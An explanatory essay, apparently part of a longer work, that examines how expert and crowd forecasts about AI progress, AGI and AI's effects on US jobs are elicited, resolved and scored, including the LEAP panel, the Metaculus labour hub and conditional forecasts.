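The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs LEAP, the panel behind the Millennium Prize forecast. LEAP's first three surveys included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute asks the same questions of 60 superforecasters, whose forecasts in earlier tournaments were unusually accurate, and about 1,400 members of the American public.

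The institute wanted the kind of experts whom policymakers would consult, and many of its panellists are prominent, but they are not a random sample of such experts. About 14% of the experts it invited had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 28% of those who responded. Employees of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the invited group but only 8% of respondents. Reweighting the answers to match the invited group hardly changes the results, but it can't correct for unmeasured traits, such as being interested enough in the subject to spend 44 minutes on a survey, the median time for experts.

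The surveys have come out roughly monthly since June 2025, each with five or six questions and space for written reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes later surveys on subjects such as hiring at technology companies. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters receive $1,000, although the median superforecaster spends twice as long on each survey. There are also prizes for accuracy and good reasoning.

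The institute plans to continue for at least three years and to repeat some questions annually. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that returning to the same people may help separate real changes of mind from noise. One repeated question is about AI's impact on society by 2040, on a scale where level 5 matches the impact of a leading brand of windscreen wiper and level 10 matches that of the rise of humans. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026 raised their average from 7.86 to 8.06. In the first round, the institute called this question inherently subjective, said it would never resolve it, and offered prizes for the most thoughtful reasoning instead.

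Most LEAP questions do have an answer that comes from outside the panel. For scores on FrontierMath, a set of hard unpublished mathematics problems, the institute will use figures from the research group Epoch AI, or consult at least three experts from outside the panel if Epoch AI publishes nothing credible. A vote can also settle one clause of a question. In the Millennium Prize question, five mathematicians would decide whether AI's assistance was "substantial". If no data exist for a question, panellists will give their best estimates of the true value on the resolution date. Questions can still be unclear despite these rules, and the institute had to drop one about AI in schools because forecasters had read it in opposite ways.

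### Three scenarios for 2030

The first LEAP survey described three futures, all set at the end of 2030. These are some of their contents:

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | AI can do about half of the jobs that take an expert 8 hours | Almost all jobs of up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better |
| Science | Good literature reviews, few new ideas | Fast improvements to existing technology | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
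| Novels | Need heavy rewriting by a person | Publishable with normal editing | Worthy of a Pulitzer or Booker Prize |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same in any American home as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |

The scenarios are about what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. A capability counts only if the system is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more than the professional's salary for the same working time.

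Respondents predicted "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario in December 2030, when the institute will ask the panel which one "best matches" progress so far. They did not say which scenario they themselves expected. Murphy and colleagues class this vote as "ground truth", but it will be a fact only about the panel's judgment of that progress.

The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. In the first version of their paper, Murphy and colleagues reported the 23% as a "23% chance" that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario. They used it to contrast the experts with heads of AI companies, who were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, so it was one of the figures readers were most likely to remember.

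The make-up of the panel in 2030 could affect the result. The survey told respondents that the panel was 40% computer scientists, 10% economists, 15% industry and 35% policy specialists. Among the 339 experts in the paper, the corresponding shares were about 22%, 20%, 22% and 35%. The institute has promised to recruit a panel with the original proportions if the mix changes significantly by 2030. Professions may not matter much, since only 32 of 408 comparisons between the forecasts of different expert groups (about 8%) were statistically significant, not far above the 5% that chance would produce.

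Recruitment may matter more. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid progress from a separate group of 121 experts. Their median forecast for rapid progress was 10%, compared with 20% in LEAP's February 2026 survey. The gap was the same among economists alone. Timing could explain part of the gap, because the separate survey began four months earlier, but two panels of respectable experts can evidently differ by a factor of two on the same subject. It is less clear whether they would also differ when judging something that had already happened.

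Panellists who vote in 2030 will affect the scores of their own forecasts. This is probably a minor problem. One vote among 339 moves the share by only 0.3 percentage points, so nobody can gain much by voting dishonestly.

### When is a predicted share a probability?

A candidate whom pollsters expect to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election. Similarly, a predicted share of the LEAP panel differs from a probability.

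Suppose a respondent sees a 51% chance that AI progress by 2030 will be so clearly rapid that every panellist chooses "rapid", and a 49% chance that AI will stagnate and no panellist will. The respondent therefore expects the share choosing "rapid" to be either 100% or 0%. The probability-weighted mean is 51%, while the median and the most likely share are both 100%. If the respondent becomes slightly more pessimistic and reverses the two probabilities, the mean falls to 49%, but the median and the most likely share both fall to 0%.

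All three answers differ once a mixed outcome is possible. Suppose someone gives 45% to unmistakably rapid progress, 40% to stagnation and 15% to an uneven record that leads 40% of the panel to choose "rapid". The mean is 0.45 × 100 + 0.15 × 40 = 51%, the same as before.

| Respondent's beliefs | Mean share | Median share | Most likely share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% unmistakably rapid, 49% stagnation | 51% | 100% | 100% |
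| 49% unmistakably rapid, 51% stagnation | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| 45% unmistakably rapid, 15% mixed, 40% stagnation | 51% | 40% | 100% |

The best answer depends on the scoring rule. The institute scores predictions of this kind by squared error, and for someone who reports a share *r*,

expected squared error = variance of the share + (*r* − mean share)²

The respondent can't change the variance, so the best prediction is the mean. In the first row, predicting 51% gives an expected squared error of 2,499, against 4,900 for predicting 100%. If the institute had used absolute error, the median would have been best, and 100% would have narrowly beaten 51%. A respondent who named the most likely vote would also have said 100%. Respondents were given about three pages of scenarios and referred to a separate tab for the scoring methods that the institute "may use", and it seems unlikely that many of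 them did this calculation.

Even the mean equals the probability of rapid progress only under special conditions. Let *q* be that probability, *a* the share of the panel expected to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and *b* the share expected to choose it if progress is not. Then

mean share = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*

This equals *q* if the panel is unanimous and always right, so that *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, or if the two kinds of error cancel out. Otherwise, the share is usually larger than *q* when *q* is small. The blogger titotal, who analysed the question on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2025, used the example of someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. With *a* at 90% and *b* at 20%, the formula gives a share of 36%. The formula also works in reverse. If respondents expected 10% of the panel to be wrong in either case, a predicted share of 23% would imply only about a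 16% chance of rapid progress.

The mean share does always equal one probability, which is the chance that a panellist picked at random in December 2030 will choose "rapid". "A 23% chance" could have been a fair description with that event attached, provided that respondents had reported their means. There is good reason to doubt that they did. titotal distinguishes three things they might have been estimating:

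- the probability that progress will be rapid;
- the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice;
- the share of the panel that will choose "rapid".

The survey asked for the share, while the paper described the result in a footnote as something closer to the panel's most common choice and presented it in the main text as the probability of rapid progress. If the survey's designers could confuse these, respondents could too, and David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, said afterwards that he had confused them.

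### How slow is the slow scenario?

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem with the shares, also objected that the survey offered no scenario below "slow", even though the slow scenario includes robots that load dishwashers and AI that can do half of all day-long freelance programming jobs. In a comment on titotal's article, Bouchard noted that Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032, and that a Morgan Stanley analyst known for his optimism expected one around 2035. Bouchard put the chance of reaching the slow scenario's capabilities by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand. On that view, the label "slow" might lead respondents to treat a lot of progress as the minimum.

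One of the paper's authors replied that panellists had to choose the "best matching" scenario, so anyone who expected less than slow progress could still choose "slow". Some respondents had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. The author also defended LEAP as a portfolio that combines a simple three-way choice with narrower questions that are easier to check. The institute had tested a version that described what AI could already do, but a longer survey tires people and makes their answers worse. The institute agreed that its results should have included the "best matching" qualification.

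The reply addresses the logic of the options but not the possible effect of the label. An experiment could test that effect by giving half the respondents a fourth option, "little or no progress". The qualification also means that a vote for "rapid" implies only that the rapid scenario is a closer match than the moderate one, not that everything in it has happened. A vote for "slow" could come from someone who sees considerable progress or none at all. Yet Murphy and colleagues summarised the slow scenario as a plateau "at close-to-current levels", which is hard to reconcile with the dishwashers.

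AI may also reach some parts of a scenario long before others. By 2030, panellists might have to choose one scenario to describe rapid progress in mathematics and slow progress in kitchen tasks. Under the instructions, which allow for uneven progress, they would pick whichever scenario fits best "in sum". But two panellists who agree on every fact could still vote differently because one gives more weight to robots.

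### The institute's defence and its correction

By early December 2025 the institute had corrected its wording. In the new version, the average expert predicts that "23% of LEAP panelists will say" the state of AI most closely resembles the rapid scenario. This wording matches the question, but nobody can now tell how many respondents answered the question as written.

The institute still defended using a panel vote. Its researchers told titotal that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so asking directly about AI progress would leave them unable to tell who had forecast well. Ezra Karger, one of the paper's authors, added that a panel is more trustworthy than any one member. He gave the example of Bob, a stubborn expert who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Bob's own verdict is worthless, but he may still be able to predict his colleagues' verdicts, and the institute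 can reward him for doing that well. A commenter also argued that people may answer more honestly about what others think than about their own views.

titotal accepted the need for some questions that can be scored, but doubted that a single number could separate Bob's views from everyone else's. An answer of 50% might come from someone who trusts the panel completely and thinks rapid progress is as likely as not. It might equally come from someone who thinks the panel will vote at random. This objection seems decisive if the aim is to learn what experts believe about AI. It matters less if the aim is to find out which experts are good forecasters, although even then the institute would be rewarding knowledge of the panel along with knowledge of AI.

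Karger also said the mistake did not greatly affect the paper's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. That is fair, and titotal agreed that this was one question out of 18. But it was one of the few about AI progress as a whole, and the institute had cited it twice when announcing the results.

The article ends by proposing a three-part replacement. Respondents would first give their own probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress, which nobody could score. They would then give the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice, and finally the share of the panel they would expect to agree with them if progress turned out to be, say, rapid. The second part would be easy to score. The third is harder to score than titotal suggests, because it applies only if the respondent judges in 2030 that progress was rapid, so the institute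 would have to contact respondents again to ask.

### A majority vote on AGI

The AGI question in LEAP's survey of April and May 2026 is close to the second part of that proposal. Respondents gave the probability that more than 50% of LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they expected this to happen, if it does. LEAP's definition of AGI requires a system that is on sale and reaches the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave 80%, and their median years were 2050 and 2047 respectively.

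The threshold fixes the main problem with the three-scenario question. Either more than half of the panel agrees or it doesn't, so respondents can answer with an ordinary probability and the institute can apply the Brier score. With a threshold in the earlier question, the two respondents could have reported what they believed without knowing anything about squared error. The one who was 51% sure of unmistakably rapid progress would have answered 51%, and the one who was 45% sure would have answered 45%, because the 40% of votes in the mixed outcome are not a majority.

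A majority is also less sensitive to individual mistakes. If each of 101 panellists had an independent 20% chance of misjudging whether AGI exists, 20% of votes would be wrong on average, but the chance of a wrong majority would be less than one in a million. Shared mistakes don't cancel out. If experts tend to raise their standards as AI improves, most of the panel could deny for years that a system meets the definition.

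The answer is therefore still a forecast of the panel's opinion. If a system meets the definition in 2040 but the panel doesn't agree that it does until 2045, the correct year is 2045. It is also easy to leave the vote out of a summary. The Forecasting Research Institute reported its own finding under a heading saying that most experts expect "AGI" before 2100. A footnote defines the date as the first year in which a commercial system beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work. This definition omits the panel and sets a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

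The year 2050 is also easy to misread, because it is conditional on the panel reaching agreement before 2100. If there is an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, and a 50% chance that any such agreement comes by 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The same calculation gives roughly 60% by 2065, the experts' 75th-percentile year, so the overall chance reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because the medians may come from different respondents.

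A deadline of 2100 is a more basic problem, because most of today's panellists won't be alive to vote and few of today's forecasters will be alive to collect a prize. Scoring gives forecasters little incentive to be accurate on that timescale, so the institute hopes to learn whom to trust by asking questions with earlier deadlines, such as how long a software task AI will be able to complete by the end of 2026.

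## How are predictions about jobs made checkable?

Official statistics settle little of the best-known prediction about AI and jobs, even though governments already count jobs, which should make them easier to ask about than AGI. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). The article paraphrases this part of the interview, so graders can't check his exact words as they can with the CFR transcript.

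### What the warning leaves open

To score the warning, somebody would first have to decide:

- which jobs count. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counts people by occupation, so a grader could add up the office occupations and call them white-collar. But a count of accountants includes both trainees and partners. "Entry-level" needs a stand-in, such as workers under 25.
- what "half" is half of. It could be the number of such jobs in May 2025, or the number that would have existed by 2030 without AI. The grader also has to decide whether new entry-level jobs offset the ones that disappear.
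- which unemployment rate applies. The headline rate covers only people who have recently looked for work, and in September 2025 it was 4.4%. A broader BLS measure called U-6, which adds people who have given up looking and part-timers who want full-time work, was already about 8%. An ordinary recession could take U-6 past 10%.
- when the deadline falls. Five years from the interview is May 2030, but a single month at 10% is a much weaker test than a yearly average.
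- how likely Amodei thought it was.

Read literally, "could" is no stronger than the "may" in his prediction about code. But he also told Axios that most people were "unaware that this is about to happen", which sounds like a forecast of well over 50%.

The jobs and the unemployment rate also need separate questions, because either half of the warning could come true without the other. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so a rise in unemployment from 4.4% to 10% would mean roughly 9.5 million more people out of work. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) counts about 31.9 million white-collar jobs. If a quarter of those are entry-level (an assumption for illustration), half of the entry-level jobs is about 4 million. Even if nobody who lost one found other work, unemployment would stay below 7%. Unemployment can also reach 10% for reasons other than AI, as it did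 in October 2009.

The unemployment half is easy to turn into a question:

> Will the seasonally adjusted US unemployment rate, as BLS first publishes it, be 10% or higher for any month from June 2026 to May 2030?

People already bet on short-term unemployment predictions. In early 2026, Polymarket prices implied about a 4% chance that unemployment would peak at 10% that year, according to *AI Employment Futures*, a website that compares scenarios for American employment.

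Amodei repeated his concern in an essay in January 2026. In July, Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, which Fortune (2026) presented as sharply at odds with the warning. His argument is awkward for anyone who expected the damage in the first year, but it doesn't make the prediction false, because the period it covers runs until 2030.

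### The Labor Automation Forecasting Hub

Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, which opened in April 2026, breaks the future of American work into many small questions, each with a numerical answer. This is the opposite of Amodei's approach. Renaissance Philanthropy and the Schultz Family Foundation are partners in the project.

The tournament behind it has 93 questions on employment by occupation, wages, working hours, new graduates, the use of AI at work and the wider economy. Most forecasts are for 2030 and 2035, and some are for 2027. In a typical occupation question, people predict "the percent change in people employed as software developers in the US" compared with 2025. Each forecaster enters a full probability distribution, and the Hub displays a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Anyone can take part. Five professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chose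 for their records on at least 75 resolved questions, must also explain their reasoning.

The answers to the occupation questions come from a BLS survey, Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), which publishes annual figures for about 830 occupations. Metaculus chose large occupations that previous research had rated as highly exposed to AI, barely exposed or somewhere in between, along with some that often appear in the news. OEWS leaves out the self-employed, so a developer who quits to start a one-person business counts as a lost job. Forecasters on the Metaculus question *What will the percent change in people employed as software developers* listed a rise in self-employment as one reason to expect a lower number.

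Metaculus says forecasters compete for $35,000 in prizes. The organisers set aside $5,000 for the best comments posted before September 2026, which they judged on reasoning, not accuracy. Metaculus will pay $10,000 in 2031 for accuracy on questions that close by the end of 2030, and $20,000 in 2036 for the long-term questions. A share of that $20,000 will motivate few people to update a forecast every month.

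### Forecasts beside the government's projections

At launch, the median forecast was that total employment would fall by about 3% by 2035. BLS's *Employment Projections* (2025), the newest official projection at the time, had employment growing by 3.1% between 2024 and 2034. Metaculus attributed this "six-point gap" to expectations about AI. The gap has hardly changed since. By 5 December 2026, the forecast decline had shrunk slightly to 2.2%, while BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) projects growth of 3.5% from 2025 to 2035.

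| Change in employment by 2035 | Metaculus, June 2026 | Metaculus, December 2026 | Middle half of the December forecast | Nearest BLS projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | −2.0% | −2.2% | −11.3% to +4.5% | +3.5% |
| Software developers | −8.1% | −10.4% | −31.8% to +4.9% | +15.8% (2024–34) |
| Services sales representatives | −7.9% | −8.8% | −27.2% to +3.1% | −1.4% (all sales jobs) |
| Registered nurses | +10.6% | +11.8% | +1.4% to +28.7% | +8.0% (healthcare practitioners and technical staff) |

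The gap in the first row equals nearly 10 million jobs when applied to the 170.3 million that BLS counted in 2025. But Metaculus forecasters are very unsure. The BLS figure lies inside the range to which they give a 50% chance, so they think growth that strong is quite possible. For software developers, the BLS figure lies well outside the forecasters' range and has the opposite sign from their forecast. BLS (2026) attributes its figure for developers partly to demand for AI.

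BLS also does not regard its projection as a forecast, which makes the comparison less direct. The projection describes what would happen under certain assumptions, including full employment in the final year and technological progress at its historical pace. To project total employment, BLS estimates how many people will want to work and subtracts a small number who are between jobs. BLS explains that assuming much faster productivity growth would not change the total, provided the growth was uniform across industries. The method therefore can't project mass unemployment from AI, however good AI becomes.

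Metaculus treats the BLS projection as a forecast for a future with little or no AI, and attributes the gap between that projection and its own forecasts mostly to AI. This goes a little too far, because BLS already includes some effects of AI. For example, it projects a 4.0% fall in office and administrative jobs, partly because of automation. Lower immigration may also be slowing job growth, according to reports cited in Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026), and a forecaster may expect a larger effect from it than BLS does.

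At the launch in April, Metaculus announced that the "most AI-exposed occupations" would shrink by 17.2% by 2035, while the least exposed would grow by 4.6%. The Hub defines these groups as the three occupations with the lowest forecasts and the three with the highest, so the first group would have lower forecasts than the second whatever their actual exposure to AI. If 15 forecasts differed only by chance, the bottom three would still look vulnerable. In the December figures, the three lowest are software developers, financial specialists and services sales representatives. Their average forecast is −9.6%, a little over half the fall announced in April.

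Some forecasts have moved for reasons that probably have little to do with AI. Restaurant servers were among the three safest occupations at launch, and in June forecasters still expected their numbers to grow by 8.2% by 2035. By December they expected a fall of 1.8%. The number of forecasters on that question rose from 31 to 52 over the same six months, which seems a likelier reason for the change than news about servers' jobs.

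### Trouble with the data

A number from an official source can change after publication. Metaculus has run a long series of questions on monthly US job growth, including *What will be the change in seasonally adjusted nonfarm payroll employment*. For October 2023, the median forecast was 147,500, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) first reported 150,000. Two months later, BLS cut its figure to 105,000, so the forecast missed the first release by 2,500 jobs but the revised figure by 42,500. A question writer has to choose between the first release, which gives a quick answer, and the revised figure, which is more accurate. The Manifold question *What will US employment-population ratio for ages 25-54 be for these months?* resolves 72 hours after the first release, which leaves time for BLS to correct a serious error but excludes later revisions.

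Sometimes the figure is published late or not at all. A government shutdown delayed the September 2025 jobs report until 20 November, as a copy on the Manifold question *US unemployment report released in November 2025?* shows. BLS never published an unemployment rate for October. Even in a normal year, the OEWS figures for May appear about 11 months later. They also combine three years of survey responses, so a sudden collapse in an occupation in 2034 would show up only partly in the 2035 figures. BLS advises caution in using OEWS to measure trends.

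Statistical agencies periodically redraw their occupational categories, so over ten years one occupation may split into two or merge into another. The Hub's rule is to keep using the 2025 categories and convert later data back to them with a crosswalk, a table that matches new categories to old ones. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't address changes in the job titles employers use. If companies start hiring "AI engineers" to do what software developers used to do, the official number of developers may depend on how survey staff classify the new title.

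Even a perfect count mixes AI with everything else that affects employment. Demand for nurses will grow as the population ages, so an increase of 12% wouldn't prove that nursing is safe from AI. It might have been 20% without AI. The business cycle is harder to deal with, because nobody knows in 2026 whether 2030 will be a recession year. A forecaster who understands AI perfectly could still miss by several points. (Metaculus has added some conditional questions to separate the two.)

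Job losses can also come long after the technology that causes them. Patrick Molgaard, one of the Hub's professional forecasters, gives the example of photographic process workers, whose numbers only halved between 2010 and 2015, although the technology they worked with was already more or less obsolete. He expects new companies built around AI to need several years to displace the old ones. If he is right, Amodei could be correct about what AI will do to office work and his prediction could still resolve No in May 2030.

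### Jobs that nobody advertises

Layoff counts miss one of the main ways AI could reduce employment, which is that companies hire fewer people. At the time of Amodei's interview, Axios required its managers to explain why AI couldn't do a job before they could fill it. If a manager can't make that case, the company doesn't advertise the post. No one is laid off, and the person who would have been hired doesn't know the job was ever considered.

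LEAP, the expert panel, has a question that comes closer to measuring this. In late 2025 its members predicted what share of new hires at the top 15 technology companies would have at most one year of experience in 2026, 2030 and 2040. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the share was 15% in both 2019 and 2023 but had fallen to 7% by the time of the survey. The median expert expected it to stay close to that level, reaching 7.8% by the end of 2040. Superforecasters predicted 10%. Some panellists thought companies would use AI and outside contractors instead of beginners, while others gave economic reasons unrelated to AI.

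The question is valuable because somebody can look up the answer, but it measures only beginners' share of hires. If the 15 companies halved their hiring at every level, half of the openings for beginners would disappear and the share would still be 7%. If they doubled their hiring of senior engineers and hired as many beginners as before, the share would fall although no beginner was worse off. A second question about the total number of hires would fix this.

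### Jobs lost "because of AI"

Anyone can settle a question about total employment by looking up a published number. Settling a question about jobs lost because of AI requires an estimate of how many jobs there would have been without AI, which no statistical agency publishes.

Some questions name AI in the title and can be scored, but their criteria don't test whether AI caused the job losses. *In what year will Al take 50% of human jobs?*, on Manifold, relies on the U-6 unemployment rate, with the share of people in the labour force as a backup, so job losses from a depression would count as much as losses from automation. Another Manifold question, *Will Automation by AI Cut Computer Programmer Jobs at least 25%*, resolves Yes if BLS data show a large enough fall in the number of computer programmers by 2032. BLS counts software developers separately, so changing a programmer's job title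 to "developer" also counts towards a Yes.

One way to estimate how many layoffs AI causes is to count the ones employers attribute to it. Employers cited AI as the reason for nearly 55,000 American layoffs in 2025, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas in the Miami Herald. But they may blame AI because it sounds better to investors than weak sales. Their explanations can also be hard to classify. When the security company CrowdStrike cut 500 jobs in 2025, it cited "a market and technology inflection point", which doesn't separate the jobs lost to technology from those lost to market conditions.

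Workers report far more job losses to AI than employers do. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% said they had received a promotion or other advancement related to AI. Scaled up to the whole workforce, 3% is around 5 million people, or 90 times the employers' figure for 2025. The survey covers a longer period, but not nearly long enough to explain the difference. However, the 3% is only about 38 people, who may not know why they lost their jobs, and the survey can't count jobs that were never created.

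Researchers can compare groups of workers instead of relying on opinion. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of experienced workers stayed stable. The estimate allows for shocks to individual firms. If a company cuts staff in all occupations because interest rates have risen, exposed and unexposed jobs fall together and the difference doesn't change. The result also held when the researchers left out technology companies.

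This is much better evidence about cause than a company's press release, but the 16% is a relative fall. It could come from a fall in exposed jobs, a rise in the others or both, and it doesn't give a national number of lost jobs. If a graduate who can't find work as a programmer takes a job in a shop, the exposed group loses one worker and the comparison group gains one, so the gap overstates the loss of employment. Some graduates do seem to make moves like this. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial employment of the most exposed new graduates fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into sectors that pay less.

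### How a trend line produces 1.5 million missing jobs

The largest recent estimate uses a trend as its counterfactual. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, calculated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the growth of 2005–19 had continued. The trend gives about 33.4 million jobs, compared with the 31.9 million that exist. They attribute the gap to people whom companies never hired, as Irwin and Brown explain, and name AI as only one possible cause, along with higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

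The size of the gap depends heavily on the slope of the trend line. A difference of 1.5 million after roughly seven years equals about two thirds of a percentage point of growth a year. The table below shows how the gap changes with the comparison, assuming the trend starts from actual employment at the end of 2019.

| Compared with | White-collar jobs missing |
|---|---|
| Growth of 2005–19 continued | 1.5 million |
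| The same, but a third of a point slower each year | about 0.7 million |
| The same, but two thirds of a point slower each year | about none |
| The actual number in April 2023 | 0.7 million |

A gap of two thirds of a point could arise without AI. BLS expects growth in total employment to slow from 10.9% over the last decade to 3.5% over the next, or by about 0.7 points a year, without assuming anything unusual about technology. If white-collar employment had been due for a similar slowdown after 2019, there would be no missing jobs to attribute to AI. A different choice of years could also raise the estimate. The period 2005–19 includes the deep recession of 2008–09, and a trend line starting in 2010 would probably be steeper and leave a larger gap.

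The report's stronger evidence is a comparison between white-collar jobs and the rest of the economy, which doesn't depend on a trend line. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. An ageing population or lower immigration would not obviously reduce office jobs and spare the others. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom might, because both affected technology and finance companies, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI either. Starting in April 2023 also favours finding a decline, because companies still employed the staff they had hired during the boom.

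A forecaster could have predicted all of these numbers correctly in 2023 and still not know whether to answer Yes to "Will AI have eliminated a million white-collar jobs by the end of 2026?" The best fix is probably to name the method in advance. A question could be about the coefficient that Brynjolfsson and colleagues' method will produce with data for 2028, or about the gap from the Burning Glass trend line with the slope fixed today. People would still argue about whether the method was right, but they could not change it after seeing the result.

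### Labour forecasts that have resolved

Very few forecasts about AI and jobs have resolved. None of the Hub's questions had resolved by early December 2026, since even the earliest depend on data for 2027. LEAP's first forecast for hiring at technology companies is for 2026, so the institute can check it only after the year ends. Polymarket's 4% chance of a 10% unemployment rate in 2026 will almost certainly earn a good Brier score of 0.0016, but that score won't distinguish traders who expected slow disruption from those who expected none, since both would have given a low probability.

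Most labour forecasts with known results are about the economy in general. More than 20 of the monthly payroll questions on Metaculus have resolved, and in one month job growth exceeded the highest value that forecasters could enter. Calculated Risk (2026), a blog on the American economy, reviewed its own forecast that the country would add about 1 million jobs in 2025. The country had added 610,000 through November. The author had correctly expected a weak year but called the forecast "a little optimistic". The forecast was a single figure, without a range or a probability to score.

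We can't tell from any of this who is right about AI. Short-term payroll forecasts test whether people understand the business cycle, and people who do well at them may not do well at predicting automation in 2035. The first OEWS figures that can settle any of the Hub's occupation questions are those for May 2027, which BLS should publish in the spring of 2028.

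## What does a conditional forecast add, and how is it scored?

A forecast that American employment will fall by 2035 rests on two beliefs, one about how fast AI will improve and one about what better AI would do to jobs. A conditional forecast separates them. It gives the probability of an outcome, B, on the supposition that a condition, A, occurs:

P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Someone who gives a 20% chance that AI progress is rapid, and a 10% chance that progress is rapid and employment falls, is giving a 50% chance that employment falls if progress is rapid.

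If A happens, a grader scores a forecast of B given A as an ordinary forecast of B, using the Brier or log score. If A doesn't happen, the grader annuls it. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) describes a format in which people forecast both P(B given A) and P(B given not A), and only the forecast whose condition is met counts. One early pair was about whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would fall below $1 trillion. Forecasters gave this a 56% chance if Microsoft's search engine Bing had more than 5% of the search market in March 2024, and 44% if it didn't. If Bing fell short and Alphabet's value still fell below $1 trillion, the 44% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.31 and the 56% forecast would be annulled. Metaculus later extended the format to numerical outcomes, although the condition must still be a yes-or-no question.

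### Two forecasters who seem to agree

Suppose Clara and Dan forecast whether employment will fall.

| | Clara | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid AI progress | 20% | 60% |
| Employment falls, if progress is rapid | 50% | 20% |
| Employment falls, if it is not | 10% | 10% |
| Employment falls, overall | 18% | 16% |

The last row follows from the other three:

P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A)

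For Clara this is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18, and for Dan it is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16. On an ordinary question about employment, their forecasts would be two points apart and their Brier scores would hardly differ whatever happened. Yet Clara thinks rapid AI progress probably won't happen but would be dangerous for jobs if it did, while Dan expects rapid progress that leaves most jobs unaffected. If a breakthrough convinced both of them that rapid progress was certain, Clara's forecast would rise to 50% and Dan's to only 20%.

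Clara's and Dan's scores can differ on the conditional question. If progress is rapid, Clara's Brier score is 0.25 whether or not employment falls, while Dan's is 0.64 if it falls and 0.04 if it holds up. If progress isn't rapid, they tie because they made the same forecast for that case.

### What economists expect if AI progress is rapid

Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts in this form between October 2025 and February 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the study with economists from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. The respondents were 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Most of the results combine the industry and policy groups as "AI experts". The survey took eight hours on average, which may be why only about 3% of the experts contacted finished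 it. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region, because junior economists and Europeans had been more willing to take part.

The condition was one of three scenarios for 2030, much like the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios in the LEAP survey. In the rapid one, AI also surpasses every paralegal, clerical worker and customer service agent. As in LEAP, respondents predicted which scenario a panel of experts would choose as the best match. Economists on average gave 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 12.6%, and the public gave it 18.1%.

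Respondents then forecast the economy, first taking everything into account and then assuming each scenario. The table gives the median overall forecast, followed by the median forecast under the rapid-progress scenario.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth, 2025–29 | 2.5% → 3.3% | 2.5% → 3.7% | 2.5% → 3.7% | 2.4% → 3.5% |
| Yearly GDP growth, 2045–49 | 2.5% → 3.5% | 3.0% → 5.3% | 2.5% → 4.0% | 2.8% → 4.5% |
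| Labour-force participation, 2030 | 61% → 59% | 61% → 60% | 62% → 59% | 62% → 61% |
| Labour-force participation, 2050 | 58% → 55% | 60% → 54% | 58% → 55% | 60% → 58% |

Participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and it stood at 62.6% in January 2025.

The conditional forecasts show that economists expect AI to matter if it becomes very capable, which a reader might miss from the overall forecasts alone. They still expect a much smaller effect than some technologists do. Growth of 3.5%, roughly what America managed after the Second World War, doubles an economy in 20 years instead of 28. Parts of the literature on AI discuss growth of 30%. The economists' main reason for caution was that earlier inventions such as electricity took decades to affect productivity. They also cited shortages of energy and chips, trade wars and an ageing population.

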